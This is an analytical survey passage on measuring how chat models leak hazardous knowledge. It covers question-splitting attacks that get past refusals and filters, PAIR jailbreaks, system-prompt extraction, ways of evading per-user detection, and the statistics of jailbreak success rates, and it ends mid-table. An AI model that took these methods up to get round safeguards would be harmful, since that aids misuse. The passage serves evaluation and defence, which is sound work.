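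Azouaoui and colleagues suggest first testing a device against the strongest attacker imaginable. This attacker has the source code, controls the messages and keys, knows the random masks while practising, and may switch protections off. If the attack succeeds, the evaluator removes these advantages one at a time and reports how much harder the attack becomes. They argue that this is a more stable starting point than the best practical attacker, because people disagree about what is practical and the answer changes over time.

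The attack on the ANSSI program depended heavily on these advantages. Bronchain and Standaert had read the public source code and knew the random masks while building their model of the chip, though not during the attack itself. Without the code, they probably could not have separated the protections from one another, and automatic machine-learning methods also seem unable to do this efficiently. The attack would then have taken many times more effort. A manufacturer who keeps the code secret could therefore argue for a better rating than "broken with 2,000 traces", at least until somebody obtains the code.

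## Extracting hazardous knowledge from a chat model piece by piece

An attacker can recover a chip's secret key from thousands of measurements that each reveal almost nothing. An attacker might similarly extract hazardous knowledge from a chat model through individually harmless answers. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring this risk by comparing what an attacker believes before and after questioning the model.

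Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters, smaller models that block suspicious questions and answers. Testers usually check these safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer what it should refuse. They report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests whose answers a judge scores as harmful. Glukhov and colleagues object that an attacker may not need an answer that would be scored as harmful. In their example, someone who wants to defraud elderly people asks which scams are common and how to gain an older person's trust. A bank's fraud team might ask the same questions, so there is little reason for a model to refuse them.

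### Wanting an output and wanting an answer

Glukhov and colleagues use the term "security adversary" for an attacker who wants the model to produce a forbidden text. Each request has a set of forbidden outputs, and the attacker scores 1 if the model's answer is in that set and 0 otherwise. The model is secure if no request produces a forbidden output.

An inferential adversary wants to learn the answer to a forbidden question, whether or not the model ever states it. The adversary succeeds to the extent that they believe the right answer more strongly after the conversation than before. A filter that caught every forbidden sentence would defeat a security adversary but might do nothing to stop an inferential one.

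In the experiments, a small language model acts as the inferential adversary. It splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones, sends them to a stronger model in separate conversations, and combines the answers.

### Impermissible information leakage

Let p be the probability that the attacker gives to the right answer before the conversation, and p′ the probability afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define impermissible information leakage as

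IIL = p′ log(p′/p).

With a base-2 logarithm, the result is in bits. If several answers are forbidden, the leakage is the sum of this expression over all of them.

They considered and rejected three simpler measures. Accuracy records only whether the attacker's top choice is right, so it misses changes in confidence. The logarithm of p′/p captures those changes, but it gives the same score, 3.17 bits, to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although the second attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. Multiplying by p′ changes the scores to 2.85 bits and 0.03 bits. Alvim and colleagues objected to ratios for the same reason.

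Mutual information has a different fault for this purpose. When calculated from the attacker's own beliefs, it rises whenever the attacker becomes more certain, even of something wrong or harmless. A developer has no reason to prevent that, so the new measure counts only forbidden answers.

Accuracy can stay the same after a large leak and rise after a small one. Suppose an attacker's belief in the right answer rises from 0.10 to 0.49, while belief in one wrong answer stays at 0.51 and the other options fall to zero. By the formula, 1.12 bits have leaked, but the attacker still chooses the wrong answer, so accuracy doesn't change. If there are only two options and belief in the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, only 0.03 bits have leaked, but the attacker now chooses the right answer.

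Which change is worse depends on how many options the attacker can try. In the first case, an attacker who can try two is now sure to succeed, while one who gets a single attempt has gained nothing. In the second case, the attacker was nearly undecided both times, so the switch could easily be luck. Counting right answers over many questions averages out such luck, but it still misses attackers who have narrowed the options without settling on the right one.

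The formula also scores misleading answers oddly. If belief in the right answer falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the leakage is −0.25 bits, but if it falls from 0.5 to zero, the leakage is zero, the same as if the model had not answered. The average score is therefore a poor measure of how often the model misled the attacker.

### Six queries and a multiple-choice test

For their main experiment, Glukhov and colleagues used WMDP, a collection of multiple-choice questions meant as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Experts did not consider the individual questions explicitly dangerous. The team selected those that at least one of two safety filters flagged as unsafe, so anyone who asked them directly would have got no reply. This left 126 questions in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity.

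Three small models attacked four larger ones. Two were ordinary versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with about 70 billion parameters. The other two had extra protection, through more refusal training in one and an attempt to remove hazardous knowledge in the other. Each attack could use up to six queries, and the filters screened both the queries and the replies. For comparison, the same small models ran PAIR, a jailbreak method in which the attacking model keeps rewriting its prompt until it gets a useful answer.

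Splitting the question leaked more on average than PAIR and set off the filters less often. It also worked about as well against the targets with extra protection. The 2025 version shows the leakage scores only in charts, but an earlier version, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), gives figures for a smaller test. That test used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions, two attackers and Llama 3.1 70B as the only target, and ran each attack five times per question.

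| Attacker | Subject | Leakage from splitting | Leakage from PAIR | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.0055 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.0004 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. Neither version of the paper states the base of the logarithm, so a score of 1 could mean 1 bit or 1.44 bits. Splitting scored higher in all four comparisons, but only the two with Llama as the attacker had p-values below 0.0125, the threshold after a standard correction for making four comparisons.

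Filters flagged few of the split questions. With Mistral as the attacker, the filters intervened 0.34 times per attack in biology and 0.30 times in chemistry, compared with 1.15 and 2.07 times for PAIR. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR does worse because its prompt has to both get past the filter and obtain a clear answer to a question the filter is meant to block.

In one biology example, the attacker initially gave the right answer a probability of 10 percent. Splitting the question raised this to 98.5 percent, a leak of 3.25 bits, and PAIR raised it to 80 percent, a leak of 2.4 bits. The successful PAIR prompt presented the problem as protective research, and the filters treated both the prompt and the reply as safe. The reply still contained what the attacker needed, so PAIR also worked through inference from permitted text.

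The method often failed because the small model wrote poor subquestions. Some left out details that the target needed, especially in cybersecurity, where a question may depend on a long piece of code. Some of the original questions asked for a single fact and couldn't be split, so the attacker asked them directly.

### What the score depends on

The attacker in these experiments is a language model with a few billion parameters, and its "belief" is the probability it gives to each answer letter. Different attackers can get different scores from the same target. In the 2024 biology test, Mistral scored 0.95 and Llama 0.59. Glukhov and colleagues warn against ranking attackers by these scores because the models start with different beliefs and abilities. As with perceived information in chip testing, a low score may mean that the target leaked little information or that the attacker used the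 leaked information poorly.

The attacker's prior can affect measured leakage more than the target's responses do. An attacker who ends with a probability of 0.9 on the correct answer has gained 0.76 bits if it started at 0.5, 1.66 bits if it started at 0.25, and 8.8 bits if it started at 0.001. A few questions on which the attacker was initially confident and wrong can therefore dominate an average. Suppose one attacker goes from 0.001 to 0.9 on one question out of ten and learns nothing about the others. Its average leakage is 0.88 bits. Another attacker that goes from 0.25 to 0.6 on all ten questions averages 0.76 bits, although it now answers all ten correctly.

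Glukhov and colleagues limited this problem by leaving out questions where the attacker gave one option a probability of about 0.97 or more. They also found less leakage on questions where the attacker was initially less certain. This may be partly arithmetic, since an attacker who considers four options equally likely can gain at most 2 bits, while one who is confidently wrong can gain much more.

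They also report how often the attacker corrected an answer it first got wrong, and splitting beat PAIR on this measure too. This is closer to a realised success rate, but it ignores questions the attacker first got right and then got wrong. It also needs a comparison group, because an attacker that ignored the target and picked one of four options at random would correct a quarter of its mistakes.

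The test differs from a real attack mainly in being multiple choice. The attacker can see from the options what to ask about, and one option is always right, whereas a real attacker may not know the options. The definition also covers open questions, for which the forbidden set might include every text that contains working malware, but nobody can calculate an attacker's belief in each of those texts. Even a perfect score would show only that the attacker knew the answer, not that they could carry out the task.

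### Uplift from many harmless-looking queries

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, call WMDP a poor stand-in for misuse because strong models answer its questions when asked directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. Splitting such questions into pieces lowered accuracy in their tests. Glukhov and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing questions that their filters would block, but those filters were stricter than many of the models they might protect.

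Brown and colleagues therefore looked for questions that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous. They kept a question if several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused it, and weak models failed it in at least four of five runs. This left 50 biology questions out of several thousand candidates.

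Brown and colleagues define uplift as the share of tasks the attacker completes with help from the strong model minus the share the weak model completes alone. The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, which scored close to chance. They compared direct questions, four jailbreak methods, and two versions of the splitting attack, with at most twelve queries to the strong model per task.

| Strong model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Improved splitting |
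|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting questions gave the largest advantage against GPT-5, which refused almost every direct question but answered 48.3 percent of the subquestions. If the weak model's baseline was 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options, GPT-5's answers raised it by about 26 percentage points. When Qwen2.5-7B also answered the subquestions in a control run, it scored roughly 28 to 33 percent, so most of the gain came from GPT-5's answers.

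Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The reported errors are about 2 or 3 points, but the test has only 50 questions. As an estimate of performance on other questions of the same kind, a result near 50 percent could have a standard error of up to 7 points. Without an expert answer key, an answer counts as right if the strong models agreed on it, so an attacker who copied a shared mistake would get credit.

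The baseline is low partly because Brown and colleagues used the baseline model, Qwen2.5-7B, to remove questions that were too easy. A larger open model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered 68 percent of the questions by itself and 78 percent with help from GPT-5, an uplift of 10 points with a standard error of 5. Qwen3-235B scored 73 percent both with and without GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave somewhat more uplift, 20 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 12 for Qwen3-235B.

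Llama 3.1 405B seemed to gain much more, rising from 34 percent alone to 71 percent with GPT-5. But it had refused many of the direct questions, so lack of knowledge only partly explains its low score. Brown and colleagues note that modest further training can remove an open model's refusals. An attacker who did this would need GPT-5 less than the 37-point difference suggests. On 15 cybersecurity questions, uplift was generally lower than in biology, partly because the strong models refused fewer direct questions.

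This measure comes closer to uplift than a leakage score does, because it subtracts what the attacker could do alone and counts right answers. The result still depends heavily on the alternative chosen for comparison, and the test is still multiple choice. Brown and colleagues describe a weak model as a cheap but imperfect substitute for a person without expertise. A person could search the web, misunderstand a correct answer, or fail at the practical work.

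The man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, instead of asking how to build a bomb. The case shows that attackers do split up their questions, but it doesn't establish how much more the answers helped him than a search engine would have.

### Limiting the leak

To guarantee protection against inferential adversaries, a developer would have to limit the total leakage, however the attacker divides up the question. Glukhov and colleagues call this information censorship. A censorship mechanism sits between the model and the user and may change or withhold replies. It satisfies a limit of ε if the expected leakage from one reply is at most ε for every query and every attacker whose prior belongs to a stated set.

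Attackers can ask many questions in separate conversations, so the mechanism cannot adjust a reply to what it has already revealed. For k queries, Glukhov and colleagues give the bound

total expected leakage ≤ kε + Σ Dⱼ, summed from j = 2 to k.

Dⱼ measures how much reply j depends on earlier replies once the forbidden answer is fixed. If there is no such dependence, the extra terms are zero and the bound is kε, much as with separate power traces. A total limit of 0.5 bits over 100 queries would then allow 0.005 bits per reply.

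However, the last step in the proof of this bound is wrong. It holds for ordinary mutual information, which includes every possible answer, but not for a measure that counts only forbidden ones. Suppose an attacker already gives a forbidden answer a probability of 0.9. If the answer is true, each reply has a 20 percent chance of confirming it. Replies that don't confirm it look the same whether the answer is true or false. One reply leaks 0.0017 bits on average, so under the bound ten replies should leak at most 0.017 bits, but they leak 0.038. This happens because replies that confirm nothing lower the attacker's confidence, so a later confirmation adds more. The amounts are tiny, and the example would not break a limit set high enough to cover attackers with every possible prior. Still, a developer can't assume in general that these leaks add up no faster than kε.

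Glukhov and colleagues also describe a mechanism that keeps the expected leakage from a single reply within the limit ε. It returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns an uninformative reply, such as an empty one. If L is the largest expected leakage from any one uncensored reply, the required probability is t = ε/L, or 1 if L is below ε. They prove that wherever the mechanism applies, an ordinary user gets only a fraction t of the model's usefulness, assuming that the uninformative replies are worthless. If L is 0.5 bits and ε is 0.005 bits, users would get one real answer in 100.

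Even then, an attacker who asked the same question 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one real answer. The total leak would average about 0.32 bits, within the 0.5 allowed. Like Smith's program A, the mechanism leaks little on average but occasionally reveals everything.

The paper's more general result applies to any mechanism that satisfies the limit. The amount an ordinary user can learn from a reply is at most the sum of ε, the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the forbidden answer, and the information an attacker gains from the reply about permitted conclusions. The bound allows plenty of useful information about a topic unrelated to anything forbidden. But unless the reply also makes permitted conclusions more likely, a vaccine researcher whose question has the same answer as an attacker's can learn little more than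 ε, because the mechanism receives the same question from both people and cannot tell them apart.

To apply the limit, a developer would need to know the worst leakage over all queries and all the attackers the limit is meant to cover. A developer cannot determine this for a model that writes free text, and Glukhov and colleagues did not test their mechanism on one. They compare their proposal to differential privacy, which protects people in a database by adding controlled noise to the answers. But a database designer can at least state which records need protection, while the designer of a chat model would have to list the forbidden answers and estimate what each attacker already believes.

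Brown and colleagues tried to detect the attacker instead. They trained a filter on examples of the attacks and measured how often it rated a harmful query as more suspicious than a harmless one, where guessing would give 50 percent. It scored 89 percent on jailbreaks but only 76 percent on split questions. They then had a larger model review each user's most suspicious queries together, which raised the score from 71 to 86 percent. Adding many innocent queries still greatly increased false alarms, and the method relies on the provider being able to connect all the queries to one person. An attacker could avoid this by using several accounts, although opening and paying for them would take effort and might look suspicious.

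## Counting the bits a language model leaks per query

A developer can enforce a limit on leakage only if someone can measure how much a real model leaks. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) proposed a way to estimate this leakage and a formula that converts the estimate into the number of queries an attacker needs. De Chérisey and colleagues had earlier done much the same for power traces.

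Z stands for everything the attacker sees in reply to one query. It always includes the answer text, and some services also show the model's written reasoning or the probabilities it gave to individual words. T is the target, which the attacker doesn't know in advance. It can be a hidden text or a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a jailbreak works. The mutual information I(Z;T) is the number of bits that one query leaks about the target. Kaneko and Baldwin claim that any attacker who wants to fail with probability at most ε needs

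N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, the numerator is about 6.64, so the attacker would need at least 67 queries at 0.1 bits per query and 665 at 0.01 bits. Reducing the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 would only double these numbers.

A provider could use such a formula to decide how much to show its users and how many queries to allow. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, where both researchers work, describes leakage as a budget: if each query discloses I bits and a user gets N queries an hour, an attacker can learn at most N·I bits an hour. But the formula is wrong for yes-or-no targets, and the experiments don't test the part that fails.

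### Seven models and four levels of disclosure

Kaneko and Baldwin tested three sizes of OLMo 2, two versions of Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1, and gpt-4o-mini, which they label GPT-4. Besides jailbreaks, they used system-prompt leakage attacks, which aim to obtain a developer's hidden instructions to the model, and relearning attacks, which aim to recover text that someone has tried to make the model forget.

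The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with the model's reasoning, the answer with word probabilities, or all three. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries. Two of the three attack methods were adaptive, meaning each query depended on earlier replies. The third was non-adaptive and reworded the same request regardless of the replies.

An attack on a hidden prompt or forgotten text succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 against the original on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of text overlap. A jailbreak succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the answer as harmful in any category.

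Adaptive attacks needed far fewer queries when the attacker could see more. In Kaneko and Baldwin's summary, an attack takes about a thousand queries when the attacker sees only the answer, about a hundred when word probabilities are also shown, and a few dozen when the full reasoning is shown. The size of the reduction is less clear, because their results section puts it at roughly a factor of ten when both extra signals are shown, while their conclusion gives a factor of ten to a hundred.

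They then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage, both on logarithmic scales. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leakage, the points fall on a line with a slope of −1. A slope of zero means the two are unrelated.

| Model | Slope for adaptive attacks | Slope for non-adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | −0.22 |
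| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| gpt-4o-mini | −1.01 | 0.26 |

According to the paper's text, no adaptive slope differs significantly from −1 and every p-value is above 0.05, but the table lists a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. That is the smallest p-value from the separate tests for each attack family, and one such result among seven models is not surprising.

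Kaneko and Baldwin also varied how randomly the models chose their words. Less random models leaked less and took more queries to attack, and the slope stayed close to −1. Kaneko and Baldwin describe the points on the plot as moving upward in parallel as randomness fell, which means attacks took more queries at the same estimated leakage. Randomness may therefore affect the number of queries an attack needs in some way that the estimate doesn't capture.

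### One query where the formula demands seven

There seems to be no published critique of the theorem, so the following check relies on arithmetic, not a source. Suppose T is the result of a fair coin toss and the model states it. One reply gives the attacker 1 bit and leaves no chance of error. Yet the formula requires 7 queries for a failure rate of 1 in 100, and 20 for a failure rate of one in a million.

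The proof starts from Fano's inequality. For a fair yes-or-no target and an error rate ε below one half, it gives

h(ε) ≥ 1 − N·I,

where h(ε) = ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε)) is the binary entropy, written H₂ in the bound for power traces. The left side is the most uncertainty that an attacker with this error rate can still have, and the right side is the least that N queries can leave.

Kaneko and Baldwin next point out that h(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε), which is true. They conclude that N·I must be at least log₂(1/ε), which doesn't follow. Putting the larger number in place of h(ε) gives only

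N·I ≥ 1 − log₂(1/ε).

At ε = 0.01 the right side is −5.64, so the inequality says nothing about the number of queries. The correct step is to leave h(ε) where it is and rearrange:

N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I.

At ε = 0.01, the corrected numerator is 0.92, compared with 6.64 in the published formula. The corrected numerator can never exceed 1, because a fair yes-or-no target contains only 1 bit of information. For the coin toss, the corrected formula correctly requires one query.

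The corrected formula also holds against adaptive attackers only if I is the most that a query can leak at any stage of the attack. The proof uses the most that any query could leak given what the attacker believes at the start, but an early reply may make a later query much more revealing. Suppose a service stores a random four-digit PIN and a random file of 1,000 bits. One query reveals the PIN, and another reveals the file to anyone who supplies the right PIN. At the start, the first query leaks 13.3 bits, and the second leaks only about 0.1 bits on average because a guessed PIN is right once in 10,000 times. The proof's limit for two queries is therefore 26.6 bits, but an attacker who asks for the PIN first gets all 1,013.

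### When a logarithmic law does hold

The number of queries grows with log(1/ε) if the target stays fixed, the replies are noisy, and no single reply can settle the question. In the earlier example, a reply copies a fair bit correctly 60 percent of the time. If the attacker starts with even odds and can collect as many independent replies as they like, each reply multiplies the odds of the answer it points to by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To be wrong at most once in 100 times, the attacker needs odds of 99 to 1, so one answer must be at least 12 replies ahead of the other. Every further tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 6 replies to the required lead.

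The lead grows by 0.2 per reply on average, so a lead of 12 takes about 59 queries. The table compares this attacker with the two formulas, using the 0.029 bits that each reply leaks.

| Error rate ε | Published minimum | Corrected minimum | Average needed by this attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 115 | 19 | 25 |
| 1 in 100 | 229 | 32 | 59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 344 | 35 | 90 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 687 | 35 | 175 |

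The attacker needs fewer queries than the published minimum in every case, partly because the attacker can stop as soon as the lead is large enough. An attacker who must fix the number of queries in advance and take a majority vote needs about 130 for an error rate of 1 in 100, still well below the published 229. The number needed for a majority vote slowly approaches the published figure as the error rate becomes extremely small. For a faint signal, the published formula is therefore closer to a sufficient number of queries than to a necessary one.

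The corrected minimum is valid, but it becomes weaker as the error rate falls. It levels off at 35 because, like the bound for power traces, it does not account for later replies repeating earlier ones.

Kaneko and Baldwin describe an attacker of this kind in a second theorem, which uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. They show that the attacker needs about log₂(1/ε)/D queries on average, where D is the average number of bits by which a reply shifts the odds towards the truth. They then replace D with the mutual information because, they say, the two differ by a factor of at most 2. But D is always at least twice the mutual information and has no upper limit. In the 60 percent example, D is 0.117 bits, about four times the mutual information. For a copy that is right 99.9 percent of the time, D is about ten times the mutual information.

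This error doesn't affect the paper's second theorem, which claims only that the attacker needs at most about log₂(1/ε)/I queries on average. But if the attacker can always succeed with half that many queries or fewer, log₂(1/ε)/I can't be a general minimum.

The assumption that no single reply settles the question may also fail. Kaneko and Baldwin justify it by noting that language models give every possible word a nonzero probability. But services often exclude the least likely words before choosing one, and the experiments on randomness included settings that do this. If a word can appear only when the answer is yes, an attacker who sees it knows the answer and needs no more queries.

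For long secrets, the published formula underestimates the number of queries needed. By Fano's inequality, naming a random 64-bit key correctly 99 times in 100 takes more than 62 bits. An attacker who never learns more than 1 bit from a query therefore needs at least 63 queries, but the published formula gives 7. The true minimum hardly depends on ε here, because almost all the queries go towards finding the key and very few towards confirming it. Kaneko and Baldwin derive this stronger bound, but then replace it with log₂(1/ε)/I so that one formula covers every kind of target.

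They also extend the formula to targets that can take any value in a range. In the main text, they keep the required precision fixed as ε approaches zero, so the minimum approaches a constant instead of growing with log(1/ε). In the appendix, they tie the required precision to ε, so an attacker who wants a tenfold lower error rate must also locate the target ten times more precisely. The logarithmic law there comes from the added precision.

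The paper also claims that an attacker needs about 1/ε queries when almost nothing leaks, and that even a small fixed leak reduces this to log(1/ε). The theorems don't support this sudden change. When the leak is tiny, the published minimum number of queries is very large, but it still grows with log(1/ε). If nothing leaks, no number of queries will reveal a fixed secret.

### Predicting a jailbreak and achieving one

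In both theorems, T is a secret that stays the same throughout the attack. Elsewhere in the paper, T is the result of a query, such as whether the reply counts as a successful jailbreak. The Kaneko and Baldwin preprint from October 2025 assumes that each query produces a new, independent pair of Z and T. The conference version no longer states this assumption but still calculates T from the model's reply. If the pairs were independent, the attacker could learn nothing about the next result from earlier replies, and adaptive attacks would have no advantage.

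The proof bounds how often the attacker guesses T wrongly, while the experiments count queries until the attack works. This difference matters because an attacker may be able to predict a result without being able to cause it. For example, if a model refuses every harmful request, an attacker who knows this can correctly predict the result of every jailbreak without sending any queries, but will never succeed at one.

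If T is the result of each query, the number of queries and the leakage may be related simply because both depend on the success rate. The moderation classifier judges the answer text, so anyone who has the text and the classifier can determine T. The leakage is then the entropy of the success flag. If 1 query in 1,000 succeeds, the flag has 0.011 bits of entropy and the attacker needs 1,000 queries on average. If 1 in 100 succeeds, the flag has 0.081 bits and the attacker needs 100. On log-log axes, a line through these two points has a slope of about −1.2, even though the replies don't help this attacker choose the next query.

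This doesn't fully explain the results, since the measured slopes are closer to −1, but it makes a strong inverse relationship weak evidence for the theory. An attack that succeeds more often will produce a higher estimate of the leakage, so success may be a cause of higher measured leakage as well as an effect of it.

This reading also implies that word probabilities can add little information. If the answer text already determines whether the attack succeeded, the leakage can rise only if success becomes more common. Otherwise, a higher estimate would mean that the result was easier to extract from the probabilities than from the text with the measuring tool used.

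For hidden prompts and forgotten texts, the target T in the theory is the whole hidden text, which may contain hundreds of bits. Kaneko and Baldwin instead estimate the information between the signal and the success label in their experiments, and this cannot exceed 1 bit.

### Estimating the leakage

Since nobody can list the probability of every possible reply, Kaneko and Baldwin estimate the mutual information by training a small network, called a critic, on top of RoBERTa, an older language model. The critic scores pairs of signals and results, learning to give high scores to pairs that occurred together and low scores to mismatched pairs. If it can distinguish the two kinds of pair, the signal must contain information about the result. Three standard formulas, called MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE, turn the scores into estimates of how many bits of this information the signal contains.

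In principle, all three give lower bounds on the true information, because a weak critic will miss some of it. Kaneko and Baldwin take the largest of the three and call the result conservative, but a provider who relies on it to decide how many queries are safe could allow too many. The leakage is in the denominator, so underestimating it makes the minimum number of queries too high. If a query leaks 0.1 bits but the critic detects only 0.05, the corrected formula gives a minimum of 19 queries at ε = 0.01 instead of 10.

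Perceived information in chip testing has the same fault. Taking the largest of three estimates recovers some of the missing information, but it also tends to select an estimate that is too high by chance. The result could therefore be too low or too high. MBZUAI acknowledges that the estimates are approximations but repeats that they are conservative.

Guaranteeing a minimum number of queries requires an upper bound on the leakage per query. For a yes-or-no target, the only upper bound that needs no measurement is 1 bit, and with that bound the corrected formula guarantees only that the attacker needs at least one query.

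The estimates also come from the queries that the tested attacks made, whereas the first theorem requires the leakage of the most revealing query anyone could send. An evaluator of a chip can record the operation that an attacker will observe, but a chat model accepts any text, so an attacker may find a query that leaks far more than those tested.

### What the experiments support

Kaneko and Baldwin report that no adaptive attack used fewer queries than the formula allows. They never state which failure rate, ε, they used, so readers can't check this from the paper. At half a bit per query, the published formula gives a minimum of 7 queries for a failure rate of 1 in 10 and 20 for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

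The slopes don't test the logarithm either, because the published and corrected formulas both have I in the denominator and so predict a slope of −1 when ε is fixed. Distinguishing them would require measuring how many queries an attack needs at several failure rates, not just the average number until the first success. If each query succeeded independently with a probability of 1 in 100, the first success would take 100 queries on average, but a 99 percent chance of success would require 459. The number of queries needed also grows with log(1/ε) in this case, simply because the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts.

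The difference between adaptive and non-adaptive attacks comes partly from the test's design. Showing word probabilities to an attacker who ignores them may raise the estimated leakage, but it can't change the number of queries. Kaneko and Baldwin note that the non-adaptive results with and without these probabilities are the same for this reason. The limit of 2,000 queries may flatten the slope further if many non-adaptive attacks reached it, and the paper doesn't explain how it handled such attacks in the averages.

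The test results are useful even without the theorem. Adaptive attacks needed fewer queries when the estimated leakage was higher, in close to inverse proportion for all seven models, and the extra signals helped only the attackers who used them. A provider therefore has reason to treat visible reasoning and word probabilities as a security risk, even though it can't yet calculate a safe number of queries. For jailbreaks, the experiments measured only how quickly an attacker got an answer that a moderation classifier flagged. Such an answer may be wrong or useless, and the experiments didn't test whether it helped anyone do harm.

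The conference's record of the Kaneko and Baldwin paper shows no correction, and there appears to be no independent replication. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reuses the formula unchanged to study private data leaking from AI agents. However, it infers the leakage from how often the attack succeeds, so its results can't test the formula.

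## What a jailbreak success rate counts

Kaneko and Baldwin counted a jailbreak as successful if a moderation classifier flagged the model's answer as harmful. Most jailbreak tests follow a similar procedure. The tester compiles a list of harmful requests, applies an attack to each one, and collects one or more answers. The tester then uses a judge, which can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, to decide which answers are harmful. If the judge gives a score instead of a verdict, the tester also chooses a threshold above which an answer counts as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of requests that produced at least one successful answer.

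Two testers who make these choices differently can report very different rates for the same attack on the same model.

### One attempt or a hundred

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed when repeated. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

A 10 percent chance per attempt becomes 65 percent after ten attempts and more than 99 percent after fifty.

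The success rate also depends on how the chance of compliance varies across requests. Suppose one model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the rest, while another has a 20 percent chance of complying with each. With one attempt per request, both have an expected success rate of 20 percent. With fifty attempts per request, the first stays at 20 percent and the second reaches almost 100 percent.

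In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in two small Llama 2 models. They collected 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20 percent except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with randomness, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

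Published comparisons have ignored this effect. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack, which samples many answers, had a success rate of 89 percent, compared with 31 percent for an established attack called GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. With 392 attempts, even a request with a 1 percent chance per attempt would succeed 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model fifty times each without a jailbreak, using a setting that made its answers very random, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88 percent and many stayed below 60, although that study used a different judge.

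Changing the number of attempts can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. The first succeeded on 64 percent of 50 requests and the second on 32 percent, but the first could use up to 25 answers per request and the second only one. When each could use at most five, the first attack's success rate fell to 16 percent and the second's rose to 66 percent. The new limit also changed how the first attack searched for a prompt, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

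Reporting an attack's cost avoids some of these problems. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably.

### Successes that contain nothing useful

Early jailbreak papers often counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce one such result, a 43 percent success rate against GPT-4, and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They proposed a stricter test with 313 requests and a language model as the judge, which scores each answer as

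(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. An answer that agrees to help but contains nothing specific or convincing therefore scores zero, as a refusal does.

To check the judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers that four models had given under 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 too high on average, compared with 0.01 for the new judge. The search's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to place higher the methods that people found less effective. OpenAI's moderation classifier, the kind of judge that Kaneko and Baldwin used, scored answers too low. On answers that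 people considered at least partly harmful, its scores were off by 0.76 on average.

The choice of judge matters just as much in recent tests. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models and judged the answers with three methods: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a newer language model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. The table gives the average success rates for four of the attacks and for all eight.

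| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
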